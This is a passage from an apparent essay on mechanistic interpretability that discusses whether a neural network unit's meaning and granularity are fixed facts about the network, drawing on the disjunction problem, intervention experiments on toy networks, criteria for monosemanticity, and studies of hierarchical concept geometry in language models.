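The word lists, taxonomies and encoders that give the "pool" latent one meaning or several all come from outside the model. Someone who thinks a unit's meaning is a fact about the network could reply that interpreters should look at what the model does with the unit. If the model handles beagles and huskies the same way, "dog" is the right label for a unit that fires on both, whatever list the interpreter uses. If it handles them differently, the unit needs a finer label. This is the strongest objection to the idea that monosemanticity depends on the concept vocabulary. Researchers can test it by changing a unit's activation and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

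### A horse, or a cow at night

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to explain what thoughts are about. On a simple causal theory, a state in someone's head means "horse" because horses cause it. But a cow on a dark night can cause the same state. Intuitively, the person has mistaken a cow for a horse, but the theory also allows that the state means "horse or cow at night", in which case the person has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known version of this "disjunction problem" to Jerry Fodor in 1984.

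A unit's activations are also consistent with both readings. Suppose a unit fires on all 100 photographs of horses in a dataset and all five of cows at night, but on nothing else. Its IoU with "horse" is 100/105, or 0.95, and its IoU with "horse or cow at night" is 1.0. The higher score doesn't show that the second label is right, since an interpreter who may join any concepts with "or" can fit every unit perfectly. More photographs won't help, because the two readings agree on when the unit fires and differ over whether the five cows are errors.

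One proposed solution is that a state means only what causes it in normal conditions, such as good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections, which also apply to networks. First, the state might then mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". Second, if someone confuses dogs with foxes even in good light, perhaps the state meant "member of the dog family" all along, which again raises the question of how broad the concept is.

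Another solution appeals to the function that a state acquired through evolution or learning. Training gives a network something like a function, but the loss usually applies only to its outputs. If an image classifier labels a fox as a dog, the loss increases, but it doesn't specify what a unit in the middle of the network should have done.

Fodor's own solution is that cows at night trigger the "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but with better night vision, only cows would stop. We could try something like this on a network by retraining it until a unit no longer fires on cows at night, then checking whether it still fires on horses. If a unit fires on huskies and taxis, we would expect retraining to be able to remove either response without affecting the other.

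But that result wouldn't prove that the unit has two meanings. The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 receives input from separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads. Cutting one connection would presumably leave the other working, yet most people would say the neuron has one meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers haven't agreed on any solution to the disjunction problem.

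The effects of a unit's firing on the rest of the network offer more evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal component, from its content, the outside condition that makes sense of how the network uses that component. Suppose a unit fires for horses and for cows at night. If the network then describes a cow at night as having a mane and a saddle, "horse" explains its behaviour better than "horse or cow at night" does.

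### Changing the unit

Suppose a small network looks at a photograph and produces two scores, one for whether the animal needs walks and one for whether it could pull a sled. Both scores depend on a single unit with activation $D$:

$$\text{walk} = 3D - 3\max(0, D-1), \qquad \text{sled} = 6\max(0, D-1)$$

The unit fires at 1.0 on beagles, at 1.5 on huskies, and not at all on anything else. The table shows the scores and how they change when we set the unit to zero.

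| Photograph | Walk score | Sled score | Change in walk score | Change in sled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Husky | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The unit affects the walk score equally for both breeds, so "dog" is all we need to know about the unit to explain that score. To explain the sled score, which it affects differently for each breed, we also need to know that stronger activation means "husky". We can confirm this by taking a photograph of a husky and changing the unit's activation to the value it has for a beagle. The walk score stays at 3, but the sled score falls from 3 to 0. The right level therefore depends on which of the network's behaviours we want to explain, even though we know everything about how this network works.

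Setting a unit to zero can also suggest a distinction that the unit doesn't make. Imagine a second network in which the dog unit fires at exactly 1 on every dog, and another unit, $S$, fires at 1 on every photograph with snow:

$$\text{sled} = 3\max(0, D + S - 1)$$

Removing the dog unit now lowers the sled score by 3 if the photograph has snow and doesn't change it otherwise. If 80 percent of the husky photographs and 10 percent of the beagle photographs have snow, the score falls by an average of 2.4 for huskies and 0.3 for beagles. This difference comes entirely from the snow, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the dog unit encodes breed. Swapping the unit's activations between breeds would avoid this mistake, because the sled score would stay the same.

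Swapping can miss a unit that does different jobs on different inputs. A unit that fires at 1 on both huskies and taxis will pass the swap test, since the swap replaces 1 with 1. But later layers might combine it with an "animal" unit to raise the "husky" score and with a "vehicle" unit to raise the "taxi" score. Setting the unit to zero would then lower the "husky" score on huskies and the "taxi" score on taxis. Researchers need both interventions, because swapping can show that a unit carries finer distinctions than its label.

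To decide whether two effects belong to the same job, an interpreter has to describe them, and that description also has a granularity. If a dog unit helps a model name breeds, setting it to zero will make "beagle" less likely on beagles and "husky" less likely on huskies. These count as two effects if the outputs are described by breed, but as one if they are described as "name of a dog". The interpreter therefore still needs a list of concepts, for the outputs instead of the inputs.

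### Five criteria

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use five criteria for monosemanticity, and that a unit can meet one and fail another. The table gives an invented example for each criterion.

| Criterion | A unit that passes it but fails another |
|---|---|
| Fires on a coherent set of inputs | Fires on all dogs, but divides into units for breeds |
| Reliably detects a particular concept | Detects dogs in photographs where every dog wears a collar, but the model uses it to write about collars |
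| Has a short description in ordinary language | "Huskies and taxis" |
| Plays a single causal role | Counts the steps of an internal procedure, so the inputs that activate it have nothing visible in common |
| Can't be split into smaller components | Responds to one visual texture that nobody can describe |

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* resolves much of the disagreement by giving the criteria three different roles. Some criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. The first two in the table fit this role best, since we would expect coherent activations from a unit with one meaning, but they don't guarantee a single meaning. Other criteria, such as having a short description, identify properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Criteria in the third role are constitutive, which means that meeting them is part of being monosemantic.

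The paper counts two criteria as constitutive. A unit must correspond to one variable that affects what the model computes, and splitting the unit must not give a better explanation "at the chosen level of grain".

A latent that responds to five unrelated concepts can earn a high interpretability score if its automated description lists all five. Zhang and Wang therefore conclude that these scores can't support a claim of monosemanticity by themselves. On the three-role account, a high score is useful evidence that people can understand what activates the latent, but it doesn't establish that the latent represents only one concept.

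The causal criterion also makes some claims easier to reject. Suppose an interpreter labels a unit "dog" because it fires on dogs, but changing its activation has no effect on anything the model does. An outside observer might still be able to detect dogs reliably from that activation, but the unit doesn't map onto a variable the model uses, so by this criterion it isn't monosemantic.

### Who chooses the grain?

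The phrase "at the chosen level of grain" means that the answer still depends on the interpreter's choice. In the sled example, distinguishing beagles from huskies improves an explanation of the sled score but not of the walk score. The unit is therefore monosemantic for the purpose of explaining the walk score, but not for explaining the sled score.

Choosing which behaviour to explain, and how precisely, is still better than choosing a list of words, because experiments can then show that a label is wrong. If the interpreter wants to predict sled scores, predictions based on the label "dog" will fail even if the interpreter's vocabulary leaves out breeds. A unit that responds to both huskies and taxis will do badly for nearly any purpose that involves telling animals from vehicles. The purpose mostly affects how fine-grained a coherent unit has to be.

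Williams and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect to find a single right way to divide up a network, though interpretability researchers often talk about finding one. Biologists study life at many levels, including ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells. One explanation may treat a neuron firing as a simple step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, different decompositions of a network are useful for controlling its outputs, understanding how it generalises or detecting deception. They mention causal abstraction, a framework for relating high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network, as a formal version of this idea.

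The choice of measurements also limits how finely we can distinguish concepts. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that to get a unique answer, researchers must first determine which changes to a model their measurements can't tell apart. If we record only the walk score, a unit that fires equally on all dogs looks the same as one that fires more on huskies. A finding of no difference between breeds then applies only to the walk score, and someone who later measures sled scores may find a difference.

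A realist can accept much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. On this view, the dependence of a husky's sled score on how strongly the unit fires would be a fact about the first network. But an explanation of the walk score in terms of dogs could be just as faithful, so faithfulness alone doesn't select one level.

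### Does a model have a definite set of features?

A bolder realist would say that the model has a definite list of concepts, each with its own direction in activation space, and that a good enough method will find them. Smith disputes this in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, after separating several claims that people often accept together. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent many things as directions. The strong form is that they represent everything, or nearly everything, this way. A further assumption is that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation. If the strong form and this assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model.

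Smith's first doubt concerns granularity. "Dog" seems a simple concept, but it might be a compound of breeds, and if both "dog" and "greyhound" are simple, it is hard to see what "simple" rules out. Smith accepts that one unit can be more monosemantic than another, and that a model might give "dog" its own direction, but doubts that this shows the world divides naturally into simple concepts that every good model will find.

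A second doubt is that a unit can have a clear role without matching any concept in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. If a unit in a network plays that role, the examples that activate it most strongly may look like a random mixture, though anyone who understood the procedure could say exactly what the unit does. An interpreter working from a list of concepts found in the input would call it polysemantic at every level of granularity.

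Smith also argues that a unit's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary with context. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in the sentences under study. Across a whole data set, many of these latents appeared to have a narrower role on the examples that activated them most strongly. Smith doesn't think this makes the narrower role their meaning in the sentences under study.

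Finally, a model may be able to do something without having an explicit variable for it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero's reason for preferring one move to another may be spread over a long search through possible continuations rather than stored in one place. If a network's ability to treat dogs as dogs were spread out like this, we could not determine whether it uses "dog" or "beagle" by intervening on a single unit.

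A definite set of features may still exist, though these arguments show that it isn't guaranteed. Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. In 40 combinations of data set, model and SAE, they found that units with higher "stability", which their theory connects with how distinguishable a representation is, were also more monosemantic (a rank correlation of 0.71). This suggests that some units are better defined than others for reasons other than an interpreter's taste. It doesn't settle how broad the units should be, since narrow units might score well on both measures. Researchers could check by comparing the stability of broad and narrow units that fit their concepts equally well. The meta-SAE experiments described earlier are evidence against a definite set, because they broke many latents into parts.

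#### Meaning from neighbours

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, rejects the view that latents are basic parts of meaning. On that view, a model might build "king" from latents such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". The best argument for it is that an SAE rebuilds the model's activations by adding latents together.

Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could recombine them to make many words, but a column wouldn't be part of a word's meaning. Grindrod argues that latents likewise don't become parts of an activation's meaning because they can rebuild it, but acknowledges that they have an advantage over strips of paper, since people can often interpret them.

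Actual latents don't look much like basic parts of meaning. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, Grindrod lists the four latents that contributed noticeably in an SAE trained by Bricken and colleagues. The strongest responded to forms of the word "grow". The others concerned words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The "grow" latent accounts for most of the word's meaning, so the SAE has decomposed it very little. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean.

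Grindrod's alternative is holism, the view that a word or latent gets its meaning from its relations to others. On this view, two models represent "dog" alike if it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. If this is right, we can't work out how broad a latent is by studying it alone. A dog latent surrounded by latents for wolves and foxes would have a different meaning from one surrounded by latents for individual breeds.

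Holism of this kind requires countable units, but directions are continuous. There is always a third direction between any two, so a network of meanings could have infinitely many members. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful latent halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That seems right for distant concepts but is less convincing for close ones, which are the ones that cause trouble over granularity. A latent halfway between "dog" and "wolf" could well be meaningful. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous.

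#### Gates and *tarouf*

Another objection to calling units polysemantic is that the label often reflects the interpreter's language. A language might have one word for a gate that people walk through, another for a gate that cars drive through, and no word for both. Its speakers might call a unit for the English concept "gate" polysemantic. Persian has a word, *tarouf*, for a form of polite behaviour that English speakers need several phrases to describe. An English-speaking interpreter might list those phrases as separate meanings of a unit for *tarouf*, while a Persian speaker would recognise one concept.

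Interventions can help because they don't require the interpreter to have a word for what the unit represents. If a unit has the same effect on the model's behaviour in all the situations that Persian speakers call *tarouf*, we have a reason to coin a label or borrow one. If it has one effect when someone refuses payment and an unrelated effect when someone offers food, the Persian word doesn't describe how this model uses the unit.

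The objection can go too far, because a loose enough theme will unite almost anything. A unit that fired on recipes and erotic fiction, for example, could pass as a detector of "sensual pleasure". We can test that theme by checking whether the unit also fires on new inputs that fit it, such as hot baths and massages, just as we can test the two-tone pattern proposed for huskies and taxis.

### Do models keep "animal" and "bird" apart?

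If a model represents several levels of a taxonomy at once, the interpreter may not have to choose between them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for such levels in the language model Gemma. They estimated a vector for each of 957 WordNet concepts from Gemma's unembedding vectors. Gemma has one unembedding vector for each token and uses these vectors to score possible next tokens.

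Their theory predicts that the vector for a narrow concept consists of the vector for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it. If $p$ is the vector for "animal" and $c$ is the vector for "bird", then

$$p \cdot (c - p) = 0$$

Moving from "bird" towards "fish" should then change which animal the model is likely to mention, but not how likely it is to mention an animal. Park and colleagues report that the concepts in Gemma fit this pattern. They also find that alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to any number of dimensions.

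*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what this shows, because the same right angles turn up practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. A short calculation illustrates how that can happen. Take four unrelated words whose vectors $t_1, \dots, t_4$ have length 1 and are all at right angles, as vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly are by chance. Let the "broad concept" be the average of all four and the "narrow concept" the average of the first two:

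$$p = \tfrac{1}{4}(t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 + t_2)$$

Then $p \cdot p$ and $p \cdot c$ are both 1/4, so $p \cdot (c-p) = 0$. This holds even if the words are unrelated, such as "salt", "taxi", "Tuesday" and "violin". Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but a right angle between $p$ and $c-p$ isn't enough to show that the model treats the group as a concept.

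Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, think that the hierarchy is real but has a simpler cause. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. We can see the consequence with four words: "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Let $s_0$ be a word's similarity to itself, $s_1$ its similarity to the other word in its branch, and $s_2$ its similarity to a word in the other branch. The importance of a contrast in the geometry (its eigenvalue) is

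$$\text{animals against plants: } s_0 + s_1 - 2s_2, \qquad \text{bird against fish: } s_0 - s_1$$

The broad contrast is larger whenever $s_1 > s_2$, which only requires birds to appear with fish more often than with flowers. Nava and Wyart prove more generally that, for whole trees, the broadest division comes first and finer ones follow.

This hierarchical pattern appears in Gemma's unembedding vectors, but also in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from which words occur together. Word2vec doesn't reason about birds or write sentences about them. A hierarchy in the vectors therefore shows that information about several levels is available, but not that a model uses "animal" as a variable in its computation.

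Two other studies address the difference between having a hierarchy and using it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) applied the method of Park and colleagues to pairs of models with and without training on images. The extra training helped models apply their taxonomic knowledge more than it changed that knowledge. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extended the search to the middle layers of language models and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player", which the earlier method can't handle. Middle layers matter for labelling because they contain many of the latents that researchers interpret.

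### Reading a latent's job from its weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examine what latents are set up to do without looking at any text that activates them. They compare a latent's encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to find the tokens most likely to activate it, and its decoder direction with the unembedding vectors to find the tokens it makes more likely as output. They call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens.

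About 24 percent of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B were semantic when judged by their output tokens. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the cut-offs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of semantic latents rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. Early latents in that model mostly detected input tokens.

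Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by setting latents to zero. They paired each semantic latent with a non-semantic one from the same layer that fired at the same position. Zeroing the semantic latent had the larger effect on the score of its top token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This is good evidence that the weights can be used to identify something the latent does.

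The test is weaker evidence of how many meanings the latent has. One semantic latent promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which most people would accept as one concept. Another promotes "Ex", "exh", "EXC" and "eks", which share little except sound and spelling. Because the test rewards similar spelling, a latent for animals that promoted "dog", "cat" and "horse" would do worse than one that promoted "dog", "dogs" and "Dog". Failing the test isn't evidence of polysemanticity either. Liu and Deng note that a latent can have a precise role in directing the model's attention to earlier words without matching any recognisable token.

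A latent's inputs and effects can also differ in breadth. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that latents that responded to only one concept often affected many when used to steer a model. The golden retriever latent described earlier is a milder case, since it fired on one breed but could make a chatbot write about dogs of any kind. Labeling it "golden retriever" would mislead someone steering the chatbot, and labeling it "dog" would mislead someone looking for dogs in photographs. A two-part label, "fires on golden retrievers, promotes text about dogs", would serve both.
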